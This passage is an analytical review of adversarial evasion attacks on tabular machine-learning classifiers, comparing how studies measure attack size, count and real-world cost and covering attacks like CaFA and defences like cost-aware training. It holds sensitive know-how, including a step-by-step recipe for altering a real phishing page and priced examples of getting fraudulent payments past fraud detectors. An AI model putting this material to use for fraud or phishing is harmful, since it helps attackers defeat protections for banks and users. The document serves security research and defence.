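These differences matter because results depend heavily on ε. Simonetto and colleagues found that a larger ε lowered accuracy under attack in 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) also reports that ε had a drastic effect, while the number of gradient steps had little effect on conventional models. Reporting that a model keeps 60% accuracy at ε = 0.3 therefore means little without the norm and the scale, and a curve showing accuracy at several values of ε is much more informative than a single result.

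*TabAttackBench* (2025) tries to standardise the choice of budget, ε. For each attack, model and dataset, it looks for the ε at which the success rate stops rising. Because these values vary widely, it calls direct comparisons between models and datasets "methodologically unsound" and adopts the most common value for each attack: 0.3 for FGSM and PGD, and 1 for DeepFool. This makes runs of the same attack easier to compare, but the budgets are based on how much the attack must change the input to succeed, which may be more than a real attacker could change it. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial models, lists the budget as one setting of the test protocol, alongside the dataset, the attack and the defence.

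### The size of a change of category

Categories such as Android and iPhone have no natural distance between them. He, Ouyang and colleagues use one-hot encoding so that the distance doesn't depend on how the categories are numbered. Every switch from one category to another then has an L1 norm of 2, an L2 norm of √2 ≈ 1.41 and an L∞ norm of 1.

These sizes are large compared with typical budgets. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) objects that switching a category always adds a large, fixed amount to the L2 distance, while a much smaller numeric change may fool the model equally well. The researcher then has to choose between a small budget, which severely restricts category changes, and a large one, which lets the numbers move too far. The paper's attack avoids this choice by measuring distance between compressed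 versions of the records, which a neural network has learned to produce from numbers and categories together. The measured size of a change then depends on how well that network has learned the data.

Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 because they consider it suitable for both numeric and categorical features. They one-hot encode the categories in their loan data, so a complete switch from one category to another changes two columns. If the columns keep the values 0 and 1, every such switch has a length of 1.41, which exceeds a budget of 0.5. Dividing each column by its standard deviation makes the problem worse. The standard deviation of a column of zeros and ones is at most 0.5, so each of the two changes grows to at least 2 and the length to at least 2.83.

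An L∞ budget of 0.3 has the same effect. The attacker can move Android only from (1, 0, 0) to (0.7, 0.3, 0), which still rounds to Android. The results of He, Ouyang and colleagues fit this. Their German credit data have 20 features, five of them numeric, and FGSM changed an average of 4.3 to 4.4 features, depending on the model. Their Adult income data have 12 features, four of them numeric, and FGSM changed about 3.7. Both averages would be expected if FGSM changed only numeric features. DeepFool, which has no such budget, changed an average of 6.0 features in the German data when it attacked a neural network, so it must have switched some categories. A low count for FGSM on such data may therefore result from the encoding and the budget, and it doesn't show that numeric features are easier for an attacker to change.

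### Gower distance

Gower distance, which the statistician John Gower proposed in 1971, handles numbers and categories without one-hot encoding. It gives each field a difference between 0 and 1 and takes the average:

- For a number, the difference is |xi − x'i| divided by the range of the field.
- For a category, it is 0 if the two values are equal and 1 if they are not.

Suppose payments in the bank's data run from $0 to $10,000. The altered payment from the first section lowers the amount from $200 to $198 and changes the device and the email provider but not the card type. Its Gower distance from the original payment is (0.0002 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4, or about 0.50. Renumbering the providers or recording the amount in cents doesn't change this distance.

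Gower distance multiplied by the number of fields equals the range-scaled L1 norm of the numeric changes plus the number of changed categories. It therefore combines the two kinds of measure and has weaknesses of both. One extreme payment can widen the range and make all other changes in amount count for less. Every change of category counts equally, as it does when counting changed features. Because the distance is an average, it also depends on how many fields the table has. If the table gains 16 fields that the fraudster leaves unchanged, the altered payment's distance falls from 0.50 to 0.10.

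In Gower distance, the highest payment amount determines how a change in the amount compares with a change of category, so switching device counts as much as changing the amount by $10,000. In the payment example from the previous section, the fraudster could get past the classifier either by cutting the amount by $161 or by changing both the email provider and the card type. The cut has a Gower distance of 0.004 and the two switches have a distance of 0.5, so an attack that minimises Gower distance will cut the amount, even if the two switches would cost the fraudster only a few cents. Researchers can correct this by giving each field its own weight in the average, but they then have to decide how many dollars a change of device is worth.

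## Limiting count and size together

An attack can treat the number of changed features and the size of the changes separately, limiting one and minimising the other, whereas Gower distance combines numeric changes and category switches into one number. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the separate approach in CaFA (Cost-aware Feasible Attacks), which limits how far each numeric feature may move and then looks for an attack that changes few features within that limit.

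### The trade-off curve

A limit on one measure restricts how low the other can go. Take the linear score with weights (4, 2, 2, 1) again, where the attacker must lower the score by 3 and all features share a scale. An attacker who may change k features should pick the k largest weights and move those features equally far. Each feature then has to move by 3 divided by the sum of the k weights:

| Features changed | Sum of their weights | L∞ needed |
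|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.33 |

These points form a trade-off curve, and no attack on this record can do better than the curve on both measures. An attacker who can move each feature by at most 0.5 needs to change two features, and one limited to 0.4 needs to change three. Setting the size limit therefore also sets the smallest possible count. The curve doesn't show which of the four attacks takes the least work, so someone who knows the domain has to judge whether moving two features by 0.5 is easier than moving four by 0.33.

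### Two measures as a stand-in for effort

Ben-Tov and colleagues use the size of changes to represent how much work an attacker does in one area, and the number of changed features to represent how many kinds of work the attacker does. On a phishing page, which imitates a real site to steal passwords, one area may be the web address and another the links. If only size is limited, the attacker can still have a small job to do in every area, and limiting only the count can leave one enormous job.

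CaFA measures the size of a change by the range-scaled L∞, with a default limit of ε = 1/30. If payments run from $0 to $10,000, the fraudster may raise or lower the amount by up to $333. If the limit is applied strictly, an integer feature with a range below 30 can't change at all, because a thirtieth of its range is less than one.

The size limit covers only features with an order (continuous numbers and integers). Switching a category adds one to the count and nothing to the size, so an attack that only switches categories has size zero, even if it switches every category in a record. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' example, switching "employed" to "unemployed" has a count of one and a size of zero, the lowest score any attack can get. In the three datasets that Ben-Tov and colleagues used, 16 of the 34 features are categorical, so only the count limits the attacker on almost half of the features.

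Like Gower distance, the two measures together can favour the more expensive attack. Cutting the $200 payment by $161 changes one feature and stays well within the size limit, so CaFA would select it over switching the email provider and card type, which costs only $20.20 at the prices of Kireev and colleagues.

### How the attack works

CaFA attacks neural networks and assumes that the attacker knows the whole model. It begins with TabPGD, a version of projected gradient descent for tables. TabPGD starts from a random point within the size limit and then repeats these steps up to 100 times:

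1. Compute the gradient of the network's loss, which measures how far the answer is from the correct label.
2. Move every ordered feature in the direction that raises the loss, by 1/3,000 of its range, and round integers to whole numbers.
3. For each categorical feature, add up the gradients from all steps so far and choose the category with the largest total.
4. Pull back any value that exceeds its permitted range or the size limit, and stop if the network now gives the wrong answer.

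A hundred steps of 1/3,000 add up to exactly 1/30 of the range. Choosing one category also avoids a device type halfway between Android and iPhone.

TabPGD tends to change many features, so CaFA then freezes features one at a time. It adapts a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner developed for images. After each run, every feature gets the score

pi = gi · δi / Ri,

where gi is the derivative of the loss with respect to feature i and Ri is the feature's range. The product gi · δi estimates how much the change contributed to the wrong answer. CaFA returns the feature with the lowest score to its original value, keeps it there, and runs TabPGD again. It stops when it makes no further progress or after 30 runs. For a category with one-hot columns, it adds up the columns' scores and freezes the whole field.

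On the linear example with a limit of 0.5, this procedure moves along the trade-off curve. It first freezes the feature with weight 1 and then one of the two features with weight 2. The remaining two features must then each move by 0.5, which is the limit, so freezing another makes the attack fail. The procedure finds the smallest count here, but in a neural network it may miss a smaller set because it never unfreezes a feature.

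The altered record may still break relations between features, so CaFA learns rules from the training data. The rules are denial constraints, each listing conditions that cannot all hold for the same pair of records. In the bank's table, for example, a rule might state that no two payments have the same issuing bank but different countries. An altered payment breaks this rule if a training record has the same bank but a different country. The mining program FastADC finds the rules, allowing each a violation rate of up to 1%. CaFA then keeps the 5,000 best, favouring short rules with strong support in the data.

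To repair a record that breaks a rule, CaFA lets a solver change some of the record's features, starting with those subject to the fewest rules. The solver looks for values that satisfy every rule and the size limit. CaFA tries to free as few features as possible for the solver to change, and never more than half. The repair may change a feature that the attack needed, in which case the network gives the right answer again.

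The mined rules are imperfect. On the bank marketing data, 88.3% of genuine test records satisfied all 5,000 rules, and the rules caught 75.1% of the records that Ben-Tov and colleagues had deliberately corrupted. The results also depend heavily on the choice of rules. About 78% of attacks on these data fooled the network and satisfied the rules when a much weaker set was used, compared with about 30% under a high-quality set.

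### Results on three datasets

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on phishing pages (10 features), clients of a bank's marketing campaign (11) and census records with income levels (13). They attacked two types of neural network, multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of stacked layers) and TabNet (designed for tables). They ran each attack on the perceptrons three times, with 1,000 test records per run. The table gives the average number of features changed in successful attacks and, in brackets, the share of records that fooled the perceptron and satisfied the mined rules.

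| Version of the attack | Phishing | Bank | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit only | 5.54 (19.3%) | 6.17 (9.9%) | 4.44 (16.3%) |
| Size limit and freezing | 2.07 (47.4%) | 2.90 (16.0%) | 2.32 (20.4%) |
| Size limit and repair | 5.52 (67.0%) | 6.67 (28.4%) | 5.09 (32.5%) |
| Size limit, freezing and repair | 3.07 (58.5%) | 4.07 (27.3%) | 3.19 (32.4%) |

Ben-Tov and colleagues report that freezing cut the number of changed features by up to half. In the table, the reduction was 48–63% without repair and 37–44% with it. With repair, freezing barely lowered the success rate on the bank and income data, but lowered it by more than eight percentage points on phishing pages.

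They also put the average share of changed features at 15–30%. The perceptron results before repair fit this range, at 18–26%. The full attack changed 25–37% of the features on the perceptrons and 29–42% on TabNet. On the perceptrons, repair raised the average count by about one feature. Each average covers only the attacks that succeeded, so some of this increase may come from a different mix of records.

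The results support a link between changing few features and producing feasible records. Before any repair, freezing raised the success rate on all three datasets, even though the attack had no access to the mined rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that changing fewer features disturbs fewer dependencies. The gain was large only for phishing pages, and was between four and six percentage points for the other two datasets.

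The size limit may have mattered less. With freezing but no repair, successful attacks on the phishing perceptron averaged 0.0005 in size, far below the limit of 0.033. They probably relied mostly on category switches, which the size measure ignores. On TabNet, the changes to the repaired phishing records averaged 0.05 in size, so some evidently exceeded the limit.

### Altering real phishing pages

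To test whether an attacker could carry out the changes, Ben-Tov and colleagues collected 11 phishing pages from PhishTank, an online archive. They extracted each page's features, ran several attacks on the feature vectors and used the altered vectors as guides for editing the pages by hand. With CaFA, they altered up to six of the 11 pages (about 55%) so that the detector missed them.

One of these pages tricked visitors into logging in to services such as Office 365. Its recipe had three changes:

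- Lengthen the web address from 112 to 113 characters.
- Reduce the number of digits in the address from 15 to 14.
- Add a function that sends information by email.

They put the email function in a part of the page's code that never runs. The page looked the same and still worked. The count was three, but the first two changes concern the same address, so the attacker could make both in one edit.

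CaFA did no better here with the mined rules than without them, as long as it minimised the count. The rules included coarse relations, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but not finer ones between the shares of different kinds of links. One reason may be that Ben-Tov and colleagues let each condition compare only the same feature in two records, to save computing time. This makes it hard to express a rule such as "these two shares add up to at most 100%".

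They found that changing few features made the editing simpler, for example when a recipe required changes only to links rather than to several connected parts of the page. They also credit the size limit with keeping changes to the web address minor, which matters because a drastic change could require buying a new domain. But the size of a change is only a rough guide to that expense, because changing one letter of the domain name already requires a new domain, while an attacker can rewrite the path after it for free.

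The study is good evidence that an attacker can turn some of CaFA's recipes into working pages, but much weaker evidence that the two measures track effort. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not estimate the cost of the changes or record how many hours the editing took, so they could not check whether a recipe that changed twice as many features took twice the work. They also did not test whether human reviewers or anomaly detectors noticed the altered pages. A visitor should not notice the changes, because the pages look the same, but a security analyst could find them by reading the code.

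The CaFA paper conjectures that the repair may give the attack away, because CaFA's records would differ from genuine ones in how they violate rules, with more features changed by smaller amounts, and statistical tests could detect this. If this is right, keeping every change small would not hide the attack from such a test.

### Comparison with multi-objective search

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) introduced MoEvA2, an earlier attack that instead tries to minimise three quantities at once: the model's score for the original class, the distance from the original record under one chosen norm, and a penalty for broken rules. If a rule requires a ≤ b, for example, the penalty is zero when the rule holds and a − b when it doesn't. Unlike CaFA, MoEvA2 uses rules written by people.

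MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that starts with many copies of the original record, combines and randomly alters them, and favours candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on all three quantities. It needs only the model's output scores, so it also works on random forests. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, it succeeded on 97.48% of loan records and 100% of botnet records against neural networks, but on only 5.41–41.51% of records against random forests.

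The count is not one of MoEvA2's objectives. With L2 as the distance, a few large changes can score as well as many small ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran it against CaFA, giving both attacks the mined rules:

| Network and data | Count, CaFA | Count, MoEvA2 | Size, CaFA | Size, MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, phishing | 3.07 | 2.03 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Perceptron, bank | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
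| Perceptron, income | 3.19 | 5.95 | 0.011 | 0.09 |
| TabNet, phishing | 3.7 | 1.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| TabNet, bank | 4.58 | 2.12 | 0.009 | 0.193 |
| TabNet, income | 3.81 | 3.74 | 0.011 | 0.088 |

CaFA had the higher success rate in all six cases and was much faster. It beat MoEvA2 on both count and size only for the perceptron on income data. In the other five cases, MoEvA2 changed fewer features on average but moved them between four and 21 times as far. Ben-Tov and colleagues conclude that CaFA offers the best trade-off between count and size. In those five cases, though, which attack takes less effort depends on how much extra size counts as equal to one extra changed feature, and the experiments don't determine that. A researcher could map the trade-off more directly by making the count a fourth objective in MoEvA2.

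### Later use of the joint measure

Three later studies that discuss or use CaFA report results for a size limit but not the number of features changed. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses CaFA to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to training records. It reports accuracy at ε values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.075. On phishing data, the neural network's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 42.0% at the smallest limit and to 31.5% at the largest. Most of the drop therefore occurred when numeric features could change by only 1% of their range. Category switches, which ε does not restrict, may well explain this, but we can't tell without the counts.

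Their accuracies are also hard to compare across limits, because they cover only records that satisfied the mined rules, and this set can change with ε. One kernel machine's accuracy on phishing data rose from 31.1% to 36.8% when the limit increased from 0.01 to 0.03, even though the larger limit allows the attacker every change that the smaller one does.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026), a study of intrusion detection, cites CaFA but uses a simpler attack that has only an L∞ limit and can change every feature. The paper describes the result as a weakness of the model, which doesn't prove that an attacker could generate the corresponding traffic.

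*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* calls CaFA relevant but doesn't use it, because FastADC can't handle the number of constraints in the paper's datasets, which have 28 to 186 features. It uses a single distance budget instead. The objection applies to CaFA's rule mining, but CaFA can limit size and freeze features without mined rules. Freezing also becomes harder in wide tables, though. Freezing one feature per run is enough in a table with 13 features, but in one with 186, 30 runs would leave at least 156 features free to change.

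## What a change costs the attacker

Ben-Tov and colleagues hoped that attacks with few, small changes would also be cheap, but they put no price on the changes. Whether count and size track enactment cost depends on five premises about what attackers pay for:

- Every changed feature needs its own act.
- All acts cost about the same.
- A larger change to a feature costs more than a smaller one.
- The costs of separate acts add up.
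- The attacker pays again for each attack.

Counting changed features measures the attacker's effort only if all of these assumptions hold, except the one about larger changes. A size measure such as L1 doesn't require every change to take the same effort, but it does require one unit of movement to take the same effort in every feature, on whatever scale the researcher has chosen.

Kireev and colleagues provide the most useful price lists for testing the premises, covering changes to card payments, home-loan applications and Twitter accounts. The prices are their own estimates from about 2022, some taken from darknet markets and others chosen only as examples. The lists are therefore better evidence that prices differ widely than of any exact price.

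### One act for each feature

As the section on counting showed, one new card can change several columns. Kireev and colleagues try to avoid this problem by leaving out features that depend on each other and treating the remaining mutable features as independent. This is hard to do with their loan data. Six of the features record whether an applicant's registered, home and work addresses are in different regions or cities, and each costs $100 to change. A new registered address can change up to four of the six at once. Under their pricing, this costs $400, although it may take only one piece of paperwork.

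When an attacker substitutes words, the number of changed features can also differ from the number of edits. In a spam filter whose features record which words occur, replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" changes two features with one edit. Dalvi and colleagues tested an attack in which a spammer replaces words with synonyms. For this experiment, they gave each position in the message its own feature, so that a replacement counted as one change.

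A substitute also makes it easier to remove a word that the filter associates with spam, because the message can still sell the product. Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer replace or add up to 20 words, and counted each replaced or added word as the same amount of effort. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in the test data before any attack, 408 after the spammer replaced words, and all 481 after the spammer added words. Replacement probably worked less well because most words have few synonyms.

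### Equal prices

At $20, a new card costs about 67 times as much as changing both the device type and the email domain ($0.30).

The range of prices limits how much an attacker can overpay by making the fewest changes. If every change costs between p and P, the attack with the fewest changes costs at most P/p times as much as the cheapest attack, because the cheapest attack makes at least as many changes, each costing at least p. For card payments, P/p is 20/0.10 = 200. For loan applications it is 10,000, even excluding income and credit scores, because changing the hour of the application costs $0.10 and changing the level of education costs $1,000.

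The cost of changing a single feature can also depend on its new value. In a conference talk on their paper, Kireev and colleagues used example prices of $0.02, $0.50 and $6 for switching from one email domain to each of three others. Counting changed features treats these switches as equal, as does any norm applied to one-hot columns.

The difficulty of a change can also depend on its direction. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* gives the example of digital signatures on malware, where removing a signature is easier than adding one from Microsoft. Both changes have the same size under a norm.

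Some changes hurt the attacker by making the attack less useful. A website that secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency could evade a detector by removing its mining function, but then it would earn nothing. Lowd and Meek make the same point about spam, where deleting the product's name hurts the spammer more than deleting most other words.

When some features cost more to change than others, the smallest perturbation can cost more than a larger one. In the earlier example, the attacker must lower a linear score with weights (4, 2, 2, 1) by 3. If moving the four features costs $8, $1, $2 and $1 per unit, the smallest L1 attack moves the first feature by 0.75 and costs $6. Lowd and Meek show that the cheapest attack on a linear score with continuous features moves only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price. Here that is the second feature, and moving it by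 the required 1.5 costs $1.50, a quarter as much as the smallest attack, although the perturbation is twice as large.

### Larger changes and higher costs

Kireev and colleagues assume that raising an applicant's income by $1 costs the applicant $1. If so, the size of the change in raw dollars is exactly its cost. Their model of credit scores, which run from 0 to 1, works differently. It is based on credit piggybacking, in which someone with a good credit history shares a credit account with a buyer for a fee. The model assumes that the other person has a perfect score and that each deal moves the buyer's score halfway to 1. Raising a score from x to x' then costs

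c(x, x') = C · log2((1 − x)/(1 − x')),

where C is the price of one deal, which they set at $10,000 as an example.

| Change in credit score | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | $10,000 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.05 | $10,000 |
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.08 | about $23,200 |

The third change is about a third as large as the first but takes more than twice as much effort. For any one applicant, a larger increase in the score still takes more effort than a smaller one, so ranking the increases by size also ranks them by effort. Size becomes misleading when a study compares or averages changes across applicants with different starting scores.

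A norm can reflect a nonlinear price if the researcher first rescales the feature. Kireev and colleagues replace the score x with log2(1 − x), which changes by exactly one unit for each deal, so equal distances on the new scale cost the same amount. But the researcher must know the price curve to choose the right scale, and Kireev and colleagues say their model is not fully realistic because nobody outside the agencies knows exactly how the scores are calculated.

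The formula also treats cost as continuous, but the applicant can buy only whole deals. Under the formula, raising a score from 0.5 to 0.6 costs about $3,200, roughly a third of the price of a deal. In practice, the applicant would pay $10,000 for one deal and end up at 0.75. When acts come in whole units, a somewhat larger change may therefore cost nothing extra.

### Adding costs up

Dalvi and colleagues, Lowd and Meek, and Kireev and colleagues all calculate the cost of an attack by adding up the costs of its changes. If this is right, L∞ is a poor measure of cost, because it ignores all but the largest change. Kireev and colleagues make this objection to all defences that limit each feature separately, since such limits don't account for the total. The number of changed features and L1 are both sums across features.

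Adding up the costs of individual changes overestimates the total when one expense covers several changes. For example, software that imitates another phone may also be able to change the browser and screen size at no extra cost. Addition can also underestimate the total. An applicant who claims a new employer and a higher income may have to forge a payslip that matches both, which could be harder than supporting either claim alone. The general cost function of Kireev and colleagues allows for such cases because it can assign any cost to any pair of records, but to make their attacks and defences practical, they assume that costs add up.

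### Paying again for each attack

An attacker who buys equipment once and uses it n times pays F + n·v, where F is the one-off cost and v is the cost of each use, so each attack costs F/n + v. Software that costs $100 adds $10 to the cost of each payment if a fraudster makes ten payments, but only $0.10 if they make 1,000. The number of changed features and the size of the changes do not depend on n.

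The loan price list includes several expenses that an attacker could share between applications. A false university diploma costs $1,000, for example, but the applicant can show it to more than one lender. Transferring ownership of a car costs $100, and the new owner can give the car back after the application.

Reuse can also expose an attacker. The cost-aware tree study uses a detector of malicious links on Twitter, and some of the detector's features reflect spammers' habit of reusing hosting infrastructure. To evade such features, a spammer may have to rent new servers, a cost that reuse had avoided.

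### Attacks with a price limit

Kireev and colleagues replace the usual limit on distance with a limit on cost, c(x, x') ≤ ε, where ε is the budget. Their profit-seeking attacker instead requires an attacker utility of at least τ:

g(x') − c(x, x') ≥ τ,

where g is the gain. The gain is the amount of the payment or loan, or the number of followers of the Twitter account. If the attacker can't change the gain, this condition amounts to a different budget for each record, g(x) − τ. A fraudster who wants a profit of at least $50 will spend up to $150 on getting a $200 payment through, and won't bother with a $40 payment.

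To find attacks, Kireev and colleagues treat each feasible record as a point in a network and connect two records if they differ in one feature. Their search starts at the original record and moves to the neighbour that, per dollar spent, brings the classifier's output furthest toward the one the attacker wants. It repeats this step until the classifier produces that output or no affordable change remains.

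The $200 payment from the section on counting shows how this differs from minimising the count. The payment scores 1.6 and must fall below zero, and each dollar taken off the amount costs the fraudster a dollar:

| Change | Drop in score | Cost | Drop per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 1.1 | $0.20 | 5.5 |
| Device type | 0.4 | $0.10 | 4.0 |
| Card type | 0.7 | $20 | 0.035 |
| $1 off the amount | 0.01 | $1 | 0.01 |

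The greedy search changes the email provider, the device type and then the card type, for $20.30. The attack with the fewest changes changes only the email provider and the card type, for $20.20. If the amount can change only by whole dollars, the cheapest attack changes the email provider and the device type and reduces the amount by $11, for $11.30. The greedy search misses this attack because changing the card type lowers the score more per dollar than reducing the amount, even though the fraudster needs only a small part of that drop.

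Kireev and colleagues measured how often such mistakes matter by comparing the greedy search with one that always finds the cheapest attack. On payment data, the greedy attacks cost 1.8 times the minimum on average. The median ratio was 1, but a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum.

In the main experiments on payments, the attacker could not lower the amount. With a budget of $10, the attack succeeded on 45.32% of the test records that the models had classified correctly, averaged over three types of model. A new card costs more than $10 on the price list, so each of these attacks cost at most $0.30. With a budget of $30, which also pays for a new card, the success rate was 56.57%. Changing the two cheap features was therefore enough for most of the successes.

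The paper also reports a success rate of 68.20% with no budget limit. This is hard to explain, since all three changes together cost only $20.30, so a $30 budget should already allow all of them. Broader versions of the search, which kept 10 or 100 candidates at each step, had the same success rate with a $30 budget as with no limit.

The attacks were also profitable. The average successful attack against TabNet earned the fraudster $125 after costs. For home loans, the average was between $400,000 and $600,000, depending on the model. These figures are so high because the study counts the whole loan as the gain, which is reasonable for a borrower who never intends to repay but exaggerates the gain for one who does.

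### Training classifiers against priced attacks

A defender can use prices in adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked records with their correct labels. The greedy search takes up to ten seconds per record, which is too slow for training. Kireev and colleagues therefore approximate the price list with a weighted L1 norm that has separate weights for increases and decreases. They give every switch of a category the price of the cheapest switch. The approximate price is never higher than the listed price, so the approximation covers every attack the attacker can afford.

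Training against a fixed budget worked when the attacker's budget was no larger than the one the defender had assumed. If the attacker could spend far more, the attacks were again very profitable. But on payment data, training against a budget as large as $30 reduced accuracy so much that the defender would have done better to ignore all three mutable features.

On the loan data, training against a fixed budget gave little protection from a profit-seeking attacker, and in one setting it raised the attacker's utility. (The budget for this setting is $4,000 in the text, but that value is missing from the paper's list of training budgets.) A fixed budget protects small and large loans equally, although an attacker has reason to spend more on a large one. The same objection applies to defences that use one L2 or L∞ budget for every record.

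Kireev and colleagues had more success when they set the attacker's budget to g(x) − τ, the gain from the attack minus the profit the attacker requires. Training against this budget protects the most valuable records most. For loans, it reduced attackers' success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy, even when the defender considered only attackers who wanted a profit of at least $1 million. It also improved robustness against attackers with a fixed budget.

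The cost-aware tree study needs less precise information. For each feature, an expert rates the cost of increasing it and the cost of decreasing it separately, as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating limits the change to a share of the feature's maximum value, and higher cost ratings have lower limits. If a feature is easy to raise and hard to lower, the attacker might be allowed to raise it by up to 20% of its maximum but lower it by only 2%.

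The training algorithm uses these limits whenever it evaluates a threshold for splitting the records, such as an amount of $100. It finds the records that an attacker could push across the threshold, places each on whichever side makes the split worse, and scores the split by the result. In an example with six records, the ordinary threshold classifies all six correctly when there is no attack, but only four under attack. The robust threshold classifies five correctly with or without an attack.

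On the Twitter data, the best of 19 models trained this way raised the cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of an ordinary model. The paper measures this cost as a weighted sum of the changes, with different weights for increases and decreases. The classes express only relative costs, so the figure doesn't mean that a spammer would pay 10.6 times as much money. The method also shares a weakness with L∞. It limits each feature separately, so an attacker can change all of them to their limits at once.

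### When count and size are good enough

The price of changing a feature is often unknown. A researcher who downloads a table of network traffic or medical records may not know what it costs to change each column, and darknet prices from 2022 may already be out of date. Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the defender has to estimate the attacker's prices, budget and gains. Counting the changed features or measuring the size of the changes doesn't require these estimates.

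Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a classifier that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. The number of changed features can provide such a bound. If every changed feature costs at least p, an attack that has to change k features costs at least k·p.

However, the bound may be very loose. The $200 payment needs at least two changes, and the two cheapest changes cost $0.30, but the cheapest attack that works costs $11.30. A defender who relies on the bound has to prepare for attacks that no attacker could make at that price, and loses accuracy as a result. The bound also fails if one act can change several features, unless the defender counts acts instead.

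Counting changed features works best when the attacker repeats one kind of act, such as adding words to a spam message, since each word takes about the same effort. Dalvi and colleagues also tested counting added characters instead of words. This can change which words are the best choice. If one 12-letter word lowers the spam score as much as two 3-letter words together, the long word is better when words are counted, and the short words are better when characters are counted. But the overall result hardly changed. The ordinary filter missed all 481 spam messages when the spammer could add 20 words, and 477 when the spammer could add 200 characters.

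### Search effort

The prices so far cover only carrying out an attack, not finding it. Kireev and colleagues' search can require thousands of queries to the classifier, each of which returns a score, but their cost function doesn't include these queries. The $10 limit for the 45.32% success rate therefore excludes the cost of finding the right change.

Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs if the filter reveals only whether it blocks a message. The attacker starts with a spam message that the filter blocks and a legitimate message that it accepts. The attacker then tries to find an accepted message whose cost is close to the minimum, using a number of queries that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features.

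When the features are words and every change counts equally, their method starts from the accepted message and compares it with the spam message. It tries to undo each difference and keeps the result if the filter still accepts the message. It then tries to replace two differences with a single different one. When neither step works any more, the number of remaining differences is at most twice the minimum. The attacker doesn't need to learn every weight, which would be hard because even finding out whether a given word can affect the filter's answer is NP-complete.

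They tested the method on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could use either 23,000 dictionary words or only the 1,000 most common words:

| Filter | Available words | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
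| Maximum entropy | 1,000 | 12 | 10,000 |

The larger vocabulary lowered the count but required at least ten times as many queries. A spammer who wants to save effort may well prefer to add 11 more words and send 236,000 fewer test messages. An attack with a low count can therefore take a lot of work to find. The medians exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's answer. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expect an attacker who knows the domain could use far fewer queries.

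*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends this work to classifiers for which either the blocked or the accepted records form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear classifiers and some anomaly detectors meet this condition. All features must be continuous numbers, and the attacker may query any point in the feature space.

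When the blocked set is convex and costs follow a weighted L1 norm, a simple search can estimate the lowest cost of evasion. The records that cost at most C to reach form a diamond around the original record. With d features, the diamond has 2d corners, each of which raises or lowers a single feature. If the classifier blocks all the corners, convexity means it blocks the whole diamond, so evasion costs more than C. If it accepts one of them, evasion costs at most C. The attacker can keep adjusting C and testing the corners until the range of possible costs is small enough.

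For example, an attacker with 20 numeric features might know only that the cheapest attack costs between $0.10 and $102.40. Seven adjustments are enough to find an attack that costs at most 10% more than the minimum. Each adjustment takes at most 40 queries, so the total is at most 280. Nelson and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee this with fewer than 21 queries.

The number of queries depends heavily on the cost function. If the attacker wants to minimise L∞, the diamond becomes a box with 2^d corners for d features, which is more than a million when d is 20. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for L2, L∞ and the other norms above L1, the number of queries needed to closely approximate the minimum can grow exponentially with d.

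Retraining the classifier can force the attacker to search again. Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer and a filter that take turns adapting to each other. After the spammer adds certain harmless words, the filter learns to associate them with spam. The spammer then stops using them, and the filter learns to treat them as harmless again. The simulation never reached a stable state, and the spammer had to find a new set of words in every round.

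The cost of each query also varies by domain. A spammer can test messages on a free email account that nobody else uses. A card fraudster may have to attempt a real payment, and the bank may cancel the card if the payment looks suspicious. If the bank cancelled a card after one query in ten, 280 queries would use up 28 cards, or $560 at the price Kireev and colleagues assume. The search would then cost much more than the attack itself. Lowd and Meek leave open what an attacker could learn by observation alone if test queries are too expensive.

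A fraudster with suitable data can avoid most of these queries by using the single-query attacks that Itzhakev and colleagues test. Queries can also reveal the attacker's goal. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their searches are easy to recognise because they start from the record the attacker wants to get through. They set this problem aside to study the worst case for the defender, but note that many real attackers would need to stay hidden.

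## Who would notice the change

Many studies assume that an attack with fewer or smaller changes is harder to notice. The main objection is that an observer rarely has the original record. A clerk reading a loan application doesn't know that the applicant's true income is $5,000 lower than stated. The clerk can only judge whether the application looks plausible, and the distance from the original doesn't measure that.

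### What each observer can see

Inconspicuousness depends on the observer, and a bank might have four kinds:

| Observer | What they have | What exposes the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | Some fields of one record, perhaps with documents | A value that looks wrong or contradicts another |
| Input check | One record and a list of rules | A broken rule |
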